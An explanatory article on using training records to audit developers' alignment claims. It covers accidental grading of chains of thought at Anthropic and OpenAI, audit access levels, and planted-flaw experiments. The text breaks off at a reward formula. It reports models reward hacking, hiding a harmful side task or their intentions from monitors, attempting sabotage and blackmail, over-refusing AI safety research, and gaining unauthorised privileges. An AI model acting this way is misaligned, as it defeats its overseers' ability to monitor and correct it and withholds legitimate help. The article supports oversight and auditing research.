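# Training Records for Auditing How AI Models Were Aligned

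## What is training provenance, and which claims about alignment can it test?

Training provenance is the record of which data, code, settings, people and earlier models produced a given AI model. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because nobody can determine their history by examining the finished model. A language model consists of weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, reports that these weights do not link back to the training data.

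Developers nevertheless make public statements about that history. They say, for example, that they trained a model towards certain principles, or that they never rewarded it for how its private reasoning looked. An outsider must use records to check such statements about a deployed model, and some statements are much easier to check this way than others.

### How a deployed model comes to be aligned

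Training starts with pretraining, which uses a very large body of text to produce a base model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training code changes the weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists the pretraining data for Claude Fable 5.1 as public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions, and it has no settled standard of conduct.

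Alignment training is all the training after pretraining that a developer uses to try to make a model follow intended principles and instructions. (Developers usually say "post-training", which also includes training for capability alone.) Alignment training commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, which takes the base model and a set of demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers) and produces a model that answers in a similar way. People write some of the demonstrations and earlier models write others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 discloses that some of the model's supervised data contained reasoning text from prior models. The provenance of one model therefore includes the provenance of the earlier models that generated its training data.

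Preference training uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person or a model looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms for this, and said in January 2026 that Claude also ranks possible responses, using a document of principles that the company calls a constitution. Developers typically use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that answer A beats answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and fit the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This stage produces a preference dataset, a reward model and a new set of weights, though some methods skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the comparisons.

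In reinforcement learning with graders, the model attempts a task, often many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training code makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. A grader may be a program that runs tests on code, a reward model, or an ordinary language model with written marking instructions. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's reasoning models learn in this way to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The inputs are the prompts, the task environments, the graders, and the settings that control which parts of an attempt each grader can read. Those settings determine whether training puts direct pressure on the chain of thought. The outputs are transcripts, scores, and a series of checkpoints, one of which becomes the release candidate. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.5, including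 "helpful-only" versions without the harmlessness training.

At release, the developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs, and rules that route some requests to other models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic kept that arrangement for version 5.2 in November 2026. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests to the earlier Fable 5 that triggered certain classifiers. A product's good behavior may therefore come from its system prompt or from another model's training. These settings also change after release, so an audit can become outdated when someone relaxes a filter or changes the routing, even though the checkpoint stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem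 configuration drift.

### Records, documents and tests

Hohensinner and colleagues adopt a definition of data provenance as a record of where data came from and how it was processed. Training provenance also covers code, settings, people and parent models. It does not require what their survey calls traceability, which means linking a particular output to the source texts behind it. Traceability remains a hard research problem, and most audit questions can be answered without it.

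Observability is how far someone can work out the state and history of a training run from what the run records. The word comes from control engineering, where a system is observable if its internal state can be reconstructed from its outputs. Suppose a developer has decent provenance for a run, because it kept the exact datasets, code and settings, but logged only the average reward at each step. If one of six graders broke halfway through and gave every answer zero, the average would fall and nobody could later say why. If the developer had also logged each grader's scores and the text each grader received, an auditor could find the fault in an afternoon.

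Published documentation is something else again. A model card is a short standard description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits; a system card is the longer report that developers now publish with a major release, covering safeguards and safety testing as well. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe both as curated and static, often compiled by hand from internal notes and dashboards. They contrast them with an audit trail, a time-ordered and tamper-evident record of events and decisions. The Fable 5.1 system card runs to more than 200 pages. Its general account of training takes up half of one, and a single sentence covers alignment training: "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in the constitution. (A later chapter does review the model's behaviour during training.)

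Cards can also be wrong. Anthropic first stated that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. On 24 November 2025, it corrected the card to say that the training data came from a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The damage was small because the reported scores came from a separate semi-private set. Still, readers could not have caught the mistake from the card alone, whereas they could have caught it with the dataset manifest.

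Tests of a finished model measure what a particular checkpoint, in a particular configuration, does on particular prompts. They don't measure how the model was trained, and two models with quite different training can give the same answers.

### Four kinds of claim

**Claims of use.** Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it uses the constitution "at various stages of the training process", and that Claude uses it to construct synthetic data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant and responses in line with its values. An auditor can settle this from records. The records would need to link a dated version of the document to the scripts that put its text into prompts, the datasets those scripts produced, and the training runs that used them. The wording is vague enough to be true even if the constitution shaped only one batch in ten thousand, so a useful record has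 to include quantities. It also has to name the model, because Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline models and says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

**Claims of procedure.** Anthropic described the steps it took before releasing Opus 4.5. Its Frontier Red Team tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised that report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which level of protection the model required. Dated reports and sign-offs can establish that these steps happened in that order, but not that the review was any good. For example, the case that Opus 4.5 fell short of one capability threshold rested partly on a survey of 18 Anthropic employees who used the model heavily. A record can prove that the survey took place and what the employees answered, but readers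 would still have to judge whether those opinions should carry that much weight.

**Claims of result** describe how a model turned out, such as Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.5 was "likely the best-aligned frontier model in the AI industry to date", or a claim that "the model is honest". No training record can settle such claims, because good training data and methods do not guarantee a good outcome. Anthropic asks readers of its constitution to keep the gap between intention and reality in mind. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and, in the same list of findings, admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

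Evidence for such claims comes from tests, and provenance helps an auditor interpret the results. It can show whether the test questions were in the training data and which checkpoint the testers used. For instance, Anthropic checked Opus 4.5 for hidden content in its reasoning on a snapshot from before the final version, because the check was expensive, and argued that the released model would give similar results. That argument is plausible, and an auditor could judge it if they knew what training took place between the snapshot and the released model.

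**Claims of non-use.** Anthropic stated that the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.5 "did not include any rewards or penalties based on the content" of its reasoning text. Such a policy is meant to keep that text informative, because a model that is penalized for admitting to a bad plan may learn to stop admitting it.

Negative claims are the hardest to test. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic used the constitution by finding one authentic record that links the document to a training batch. But to confirm that no reward ever depended on reasoning text, the auditor must account for every grader in every reinforcement learning run that contributed to the weights, including runs that crashed and restarted and graders used for only a day. If the auditor searches the records and finds no such reward, it may never have existed, or nobody may have logged it.

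Sampling works only for frequent violations. If a fraction f of training episodes (single attempts at a task) breaks the rule, and the auditor reads n episodes at random, the chance of missing every violation is (1 − f)^n. When 8% of episodes are affected, reading 36 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. When one in 10,000 is affected, the auditor needs to read about 30,000 for the same chance, and even then the result covers only the episodes on file. Reading the code that assembles each grader's input is far more efficient because one template governs many episodes, provided the auditor can establish that training used this code.

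The developer may also be sincerely mistaken. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both later discovered that graders had accidentally read the chains of thought of other models, in 8% of episodes in Anthropic's case. Even if Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.5 is literally true, pressure on how reasoning looks could have reached the model through a predecessor, because the supervised data included reasoning from prior models, as Anthropic disclosed after making the statement.

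The wording of a claim can make it hard to test. Anthropic also stated that Opus 4.5 "was never trained on any prompts that resemble" honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model the chance to do something seriously wrong. The auditor and developer have to agree on what counts as resemblance before anyone can search for such prompts.

### Who the auditor is, and what the auditor sees

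Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance. Within an audit, they distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Work with training provenance is mostly verification.

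An internal team, such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, is best placed to open any log and question the engineer who wrote the code. But its members work for the company whose launch date depends on their findings, and Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety staff to narrow their scope or sign off early. An outside firm sees only what its contract allows, and the terms rarely become public. A regulator can demand records where a current statute gives it the power. Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

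Their proposal grades audits into four assurance levels, with access accumulating from each level to the next.

| Level | Length | Access to training evidence | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several checkpoints through an interface; the company's attestations about training | Undisclosed runs; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Samples of training logs; subsets of training data; records of computing use and of decisions | Anything outside the samples; hidden runs |
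| 3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logging across all infrastructure; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

The lower audit levels in the table are not enough to test all four kinds of claim. At level 1, the auditor relies on the developer's account of training and so cannot test a claim of non-use. Level 2 is enough to test many claims of use and procedure. To test a negative claim about a whole training history, the auditor needs at least level 3, which Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 might become feasible in early 2027 at the earliest. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars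 a year.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has described a review with less access than any of these. Its staff read a draft of OpenAI's analysis of the accidental grading and mostly agreed with it. But the reviewer considered the scale of the reinforcement learning the most important missing fact, and it was commercially sensitive. OpenAI staff also called one worrying scenario unlikely without being able to share their reasons. The reviewer found the analysis very reasonable if the undisclosed facts were favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had reported selectively.

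In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going much further by embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. The company could redact sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports two objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects evaluators who work inside a company to adopt its outlook. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, doubts that access to documents is what limits auditors. He argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need above all to talk to the staff.

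## What do training records show that tests of the finished model miss?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each discovered that graders had read chains of thought when staff believed the graders could not. Anthropic made one of these discoveries after an outside reviewer asked how it had trained a model, and OpenAI made another by running an automated scan over old training runs. Neither discovery came from testing a finished model, and it is hard to design a test that would have revealed what the graders had read.

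When a grader reads a model's reasoning, the model can gain reward by making that reasoning look good. Suppose a model writes that the tests are weak and that it will hard-code the expected outputs, and the grader lowers its score for admitting this. The model can recover the reward by stopping the hard-coding or by no longer mentioning it. A developer who reads the reasoning to catch cheating would see the same improvement in both cases.

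### Opus 4 and a wrong first answer

In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed little danger, partly on the grounds that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. To check this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). One was that the model had received no negative reward directly for reasoning about topics such as scheming, deception or reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading).

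Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report, and in the published version it acknowledges that training probably discouraged Opus 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic attributes the error to internal miscommunications that became clear only when METR asked. It had no strict policy against such pressure at the time, so it had not broken a promise, but it had given its reviewer an unreliable account of its training, apparently in good faith.

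This complicates Maurice Chiodo's advice that auditors should above all talk to the staff. METR made progress by doing so, but the staff's first answer was unreliable, and Anthropic had to examine the training to correct it.

The discovery also made one behavioural test less reassuring. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. With its reasoning switched on, Opus 4 could not keep from mentioning the side task, but the prompt had told it about that task. If a model had picked up a bad goal in training and had also learned not to write about it, the goal might never appear in its reasoning. METR raised a similar objection and counted it among the three significant issues in its review. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

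### The errors in later Claude models

Anthropic moved away from training on the chain of thought with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so that it could put more trust in what its models write in their reasoning. On 5 December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card confirming that it had again not trained on the chain of thought. Outsiders could by then hold the company to this stated practice.

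In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the reward depend on reasoning text in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate share of the episodes occurred late in training.

Two months later, Anthropic reported a much larger error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April. Reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, and in some cases the text reached reward models. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic later disclosed it in Claude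 Opus 4.7, at 7.8% of episodes.

The error persisted through the training of four models and was disclosed about two months after the release of Opus 4.6. Until then, anyone who relied on the Opus 4.6 system card would have believed that graders had seen the model's reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes. Anthropic's 8% figure is for Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research applies it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 too. If that is right, the card understated the total exposure of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 800 or more.

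Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. Overall, it judged that the errors it had found in its processes did not pose significant safety risks at this level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

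Behavioural tests did detect changes in these models. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.5 referred to the secret side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, a rate Anthropic described as significantly higher than for earlier models. For Mythos Preview, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about zero to about 3.8%.

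Pressure on the reasoning text could produce results like these, and so could a general gain in ability. In February, Anthropic offered two other explanations for the behaviour of its newer models, that they had learned from the reasoning text of earlier Claude models and that they sometimes did their thinking in the part of the answer that users see. Auditors can't tell these causes apart from the scores alone, but if they know where the error occurred, they can at least look for its effects. A reader of Redwood's post on the incident wondered whether the models control their reasoning better in software engineering than in the three affected areas. Making that comparison requires knowing from the training history which areas were affected.

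Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding coded messages in its reasoning. It took 11,000 mathematics transcripts and had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy any code. It then fine-tuned the Opus 4.6 base model on either the original or the paraphrased text, and the two versions did about equally well on a mathematics competition. This is decent evidence that the model does not rely on a secret code in mathematics. But a model that had learned to leave something out of its reasoning would also pass the test, because paraphrasing does not restore what was left out.

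### How hard the errors were to catch

The most critical account of these events is Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). Redwood mainly objects that the error was repeated, and argues that after the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have reworked its development process so that the same kind of exposure could not happen again.

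Redwood thinks that someone who read 100 random samples of the exact text that graders received would probably have noticed the larger error. It affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that none of the 100 samples would contain it is about one in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood therefore suggests extra checks on the end of training, where the smaller error was concentrated and may have had more influence. It also proposes an automated test in which a program alters only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

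Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses from outside the company. Redwood also suggests that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, but says it is speculating. It adds that the person reading the samples has to know that graders are not supposed to see the reasoning, a condition that looks important given the Opus 4 case.

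In the same post, Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report does not rely heavily on the chain of thought being readable, so keeping it free of pressure was not a top priority. Redwood also does not consider these incidents typical of how carefully Anthropic carries out its safety work.

It also congratulates OpenAI on "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its chains of thought free of this pressure. Redwood had reasonable grounds for this. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, as the reasoning model o3 had done in published examples, and Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard on the problem. But OpenAI's own scan later found that graders had read the reasoning of some of its recent models.

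### OpenAI's scan

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects whether a grader can see the chain of thought, and ran it on past training runs. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's analysis, a grader with this access had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage, based mainly on two checks. It compared the scores that the affected graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also found that its monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and again the score did not change. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

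Redwood's reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the discovery had caused. The remaining concern comes from effects too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect. Even two graders that cannot see the reasoning will disagree perhaps 3% of the time if their instructions differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of cases, the measurements could not distinguish that effect from ordinary disagreement.

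An effect of 1% on 1.5% of the training could still involve many tokens. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer supposes it may have, up to 1.5 billion of them would have put some pressure on the reasoning. That is plausibly more reinforcement learning than most published research on the subject has used.

To illustrate the danger, the reviewer imagines that the model mentions wanting power in its reasoning in 0.1% of the attempts the faulty grader scored, and that the grader gives exactly those attempts worse scores. This would affect about 15 in every million attempts overall. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, which looks like a multiplication error.) Over a long run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had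 suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately trained models under pressure on their reasoning. All but one of them had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It was less persuaded about rare admissions of bad intentions, because reinforcement learning may change different properties at different speeds.

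OpenAI could do this work only because it could still examine its old runs. The scan had to establish what each grader had received, the score comparison required the affected grader, and the tracking required measurements from different stages of training. If OpenAI had kept only the released weights, it would not have known there was anything to investigate.

### Pressure that passes from model to model

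Pressure on reasoning can also reach a model through its predecessors, as may have happened with Opus 4.5. Anthropic began training Opus 4.6's behaviour on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview also learned from earlier models' transcripts early in its training. Anthropic acknowledges that this chain leads back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It also screened some of the supervised data with filters that could read the chain of thought.

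Spillover is another indirect way that training can affect a model's reasoning. When graders reward a certain style in answers, the model may carry that style into its reasoning, even though no grader reads it. Redwood Research suspects that these indirect routes matter more than the accidental exposures. In its post, one author guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, and that this is largely due to Anthropic's training but not mainly to the accidental exposures.

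To judge a claim of non-use, an auditor therefore needs the same evidence for the parent models, and for their parents.

### Experiments with planted flaws

We cannot estimate from company incidents how often an auditor without records would miss a flaw, because nobody knows which flaws remain undiscovered. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and see which auditors find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases, and it exploited those five as well. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, which is a more general objective than the training had directly rewarded.

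Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three worked out the hidden objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find it.

This is the most direct evidence that access beyond the finished product helps an auditor, but it doesn't show how much the records alone helped. The team that failed lacked the weights as well as the data, and there were only four teams. The flaw was also unusually easy to find in the data because the training set included documents describing the biases in plain English, which a real developer who accidentally rewards flattery will not have.

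METR was unimpressed for a related reason. It was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, could catch behaviours so broad, common and easily triggered. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated problems, and it thought the experiment provided little evidence about that.

Experiments are more realistic when the flaw arises from training itself. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught a model about ways of cheating and then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code. After the researchers added ordinary safety training based on chat prompts, the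 model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent.

An auditor who ran only the chat-like tests would have passed this model. Reading transcripts from the reinforcement learning stage could have revealed the cheating and given the auditor a reason to test the model as an agent. In Anthropic's 2026 Hacker-Opus study, a model trained in exploitable environments also looked aligned in broad audits.

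An exploitable environment does not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Anthropic says that small modifications to its normal training have not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. It also warns that this finding may not carry over to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, because its work on emergent misalignment used Claude Sonnet 4 models. An auditor who finds reward hacking in the records therefore knows where to look next, but still needs tests to determine whether the model has become generally untrustworthy.

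### What a complete record leaves open

An auditor who had every training example, score, and line of code would know exactly what the developer had trained the model on, but could still be wrong about what the model had learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. A perfect log of every level, move and reward in that training would fit equally well whether the agent wants the coin or wants to go right. To find out which, someone has to move the coin and watch what the agent does.

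Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that shows up in the data used after pretraining from misalignment that does not. If training directly rewards a model for faking test results, reviewers can find the episodes. They are much less likely to find the source of a behaviour that the model picked up from its pretraining text and that later training failed to remove. Anthropic believes this is how Claude models came to attempt blackmail in some staged scenarios. It also considers it possible that a model could reason deceptively and deliberately produce harmless-looking data during training. The records would then be authentic and complete but still misleading.

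A mixture of training data can cause problems even when every example in it is harmless. One Anthropic model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing safety datasets, which had led the model to react to the style of certain prompts. A reviewer could have read those datasets one example at a time without finding anything wrong. Anthropic found the cause by starting from the refusals and showing experimentally that the stylistic features changed the refusal rate.

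In other cases, nobody can see the problem in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They took a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the remaining numbers. The second model became fond of owls too. The researchers got similar results when the trait was misalignment, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning text instead of numbers.

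An auditor could read every one of those number sequences and learn nothing about owls. The researchers did not observe the effect when the two models had different base models, so an auditor with a record of which model generated the data, and which base model each one started from, could see that a hidden trait could have passed between them. The auditor could then test the teacher.

Sometimes training records and tests both fail to show how risky a model is. When Anthropic first deployed Mythos Preview internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Its review of training had found reward hacking that loosely resembled the later trouble, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. The most concerning early behaviour appeared when staff used the model in complex settings, not in the company's test suite. Anthropic regards this behaviour mainly as accidental misgeneralisation,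 and would not expect direct evidence of it in the training data. It responded by adding training environments that penalised behaviours such as gaining unauthorised privileges and using destructive workarounds.

### How far one can stand in for the other

Behavioural tests can sometimes show that a developer used particular training data, even when the record is missing. Early checkpoints of Opus 4 would occasionally adopt the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own research papers. Anthropic concluded that these checkpoints had probably been trained on the published transcripts of that research. Test designers use the same effect when they put a canary string, a unique string of characters, into a dataset. Developers can use the string to filter the dataset out of training, and a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on text containing it. But a model's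 failure to reproduce the string is very weak evidence that the dataset was left out, since models can't reproduce most of the text they are trained on.

The same asymmetry makes tests a poor substitute for training records when checking that something never happened. Every result described above for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 could have occurred whether or not graders read the reasoning. Repeating the training without the fault, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, gives better evidence of the fault's effects, but it requires already knowing about the fault and having the original data, code and settings.

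Auditors also need training records to judge whether a test score can be trusted. Anthropic says that it keeps its main monitoring and auditing methods out of training. When one of these methods reveals a problem, staff develop a fix using a separate, simpler test, and they train on a third set of data. If the model were trained on the auditing methods themselves, it might learn to do well only on the audit. Its score would look the same as that of a model that behaves well in general, so the auditor has to check the training data and the history of fixes before trusting the score. During reinforcement learning, for example, Opus 4 saw a small number of examples from a data-generating system that Anthropic also used in evaluation. Anthropic called the number negligible, but an auditor could confirm that only from the training records.

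Records cannot replace tests either, because they can leave open which goal a model learned, as the log of the coin game does. At most, a good history narrows the list of things to test for. Anthropic rates the assurance it gets from its own training process as "moderately strong", and the rest of its case does not depend on misalignment being visible in training. An auditor with less access than Anthropic has no reason to rely on the records more heavily. But only the records can show whether a grader ever read the model's reasoning.

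## What must be recorded about data, rewards and graders?

An auditor can work out which records are needed to check a claim by asking what would prove it false. A single grader input containing the model's chain of thought would disprove the claim "no grader saw the chain of thought", so the developer has to keep grader inputs. The claim "we trained the model on our principles" would be false if no training example came from those principles, so the developer has to record which document each example came from.

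Few developers publish enough to show what such records look like in practice. One exception is the team behind Apertus, a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the alignment training of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B). They say readers can trace every claim in their account to released files, and they give enough detail to show where a shorter summary would have misled people.

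### Fine-tuning data

The developer needs to record a hash of each data file it used, because a name and a download link don't identify which version of a dataset it used. Hohensinner and colleagues note that data sources change as people edit them, and that earlier versions can become inaccessible.

The record also needs to show how much of each dataset the run consumed, which can differ from what staff prepared. The Apertus team's candidate pool of image data held 157.8 billion tokens, and the final pool for the 8B run held 143.4 billion. For the audio data, Xu and colleagues warn that their counts show what was available to the runs, not how often the runs sampled or repeated it. The unit matters too, since text made up 13.6% of the sequences in the 8B run but only 7.8% of the tokens.

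Such counts also show how much a developer used the material it says it used. The Apertus developers publish a charter of principles they want their models to follow. Of the 3,707,851 text examples in their fine-tuning mixture, 88, or about one in 42,000, come from a set called Swiss Charter Q&A, although the team also used the charter in a separate, later stage.

A training program can give each example a weight, which sets how strongly, and sometimes in which direction, the example changes the model. Anthropic once set such weights incorrectly and trained a model to imitate infractions in some samples, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report. An auditor who had the examples but not the weights could easily have missed this error.

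Each example also needs a record of the person or model that wrote it. The Apertus team generated reasoning text for mathematics and instruction following with four models from other developers: Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and MiniMax-M2.7. In one multilingual dataset, the team noticed that some answers named a different model, EuroLLM. It had three other models rewrite the answers, choosing among the three at random. If an auditor comes to distrust one of the three, a summary that lists them all is not enough to identify the answers that model wrote. The Apertus models have their own base model, so they are unlikely to have picked up hidden traits as the owl-loving teacher's student did, but judging that requires knowing which models wrote the data. Hohensinner and colleagues add that model-written data puts a second layer of unknown sources beneath the first.

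For each filter, the developer should keep the rule, the threshold, the number of examples before and after filtering, and evidence that the filter ran. The Apertus team searched its fine-tuning data for runs of words that matched any of 595 benchmarks, then inspected the matches. In one dataset the filter flagged 9,114 examples. The team read a random sample of 100 and estimated that about 71% were real translations of benchmark questions. An auditor can repeat that check if the developer keeps the flagged examples.

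Developers can easily forget to record evidence that the filter ran. According to the same commentary, an Anthropic classifier for biological risks did not run on one stream of contractor conversations for 11 months, and misconfigured filters let transcripts from alignment research into the training data of several model generations. A daily count of removed examples would reveal a filter that isn't running, because the count would stay at zero. The commentary also suggests regularly planting examples that the filter should catch.

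Training records should include models that shaped the data without writing any of it. Before the main fine-tuning run, the Apertus team trained an auxiliary checkpoint and gave it eight attempts at each prompt with a checkable answer. If at least one attempt succeeded, the prompt went into the final mixture without reasoning text. If all eight failed, the team added reasoning that it had verified. The released weights don't descend from this checkpoint, but its results determined which problems were used to teach the model to reason at length, so it should be recorded for the same reason a filter is.

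### Preference judgements and reward models

When people compare answers, the developer should keep the instructions the raters had at the time, exactly what appeared on their screens, and every raw judgement with a pseudonym for the rater. The instructions may have told raters to favour confident answers, or the screen may have shown them the model's reasoning, and a file that lists only the winning and losing answers would not show either.

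When a model does the judging, its prompt takes the place of the instructions. The Apertus team asked a large Qwen model to rate answers from 1 to 5, separately for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each criterion, the team calculated the expected rating, s = Σ k·p(k), where p(k) is the probability the model gave to rating k, rather than using the rating the model printed. It averaged the four results, paired the best-scoring answer to each prompt with the worst, and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model.

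That procedure produced a fixed dataset, and only the 70B model trained on it. Both models also went through online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers during training and a grader scores them immediately. To save time, the team used a smaller grader here and had it score only helpfulness. The 8B model's DPO training therefore never used an honesty score, although Xu and colleagues introduce DPO as aligning the models with truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They disclose this and defend it on the grounds that the four scores were highly correlated. They may well be right, but someone who read only a one-paragraph summary would have believed that the team had trained the 8B model directly for honesty.

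Online training also produces grader scores that are lost unless someone saves them. The 8B run went through 242,688 prompts and generated 12 answers to each, so the grader scored about 2.9 million answers. Training used only the best and worst answer to each prompt and discarded the other ten. The team has released its fixed pool of scored answers and the pairs it built from them, but its list of released datasets does not include the pairs used to train the 8B model.

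A reward model needs its own record of its parent checkpoint, preference dataset, training code and version number. If raters saw reasoning text when comparing responses, a reward model trained on their comparisons may have learned to score reasoning text, even if the developer didn't intend it. A developer that uses another company's model as a grader can record a hash of the model's weights, but usually can't say how the other company trained it.

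### Rewards, principles and parent checkpoints

In reinforcement learning, the reward for one attempt is often a weighted sum:

R = w₁·g₁(x₁) + w₂·g₂(x₂) + …

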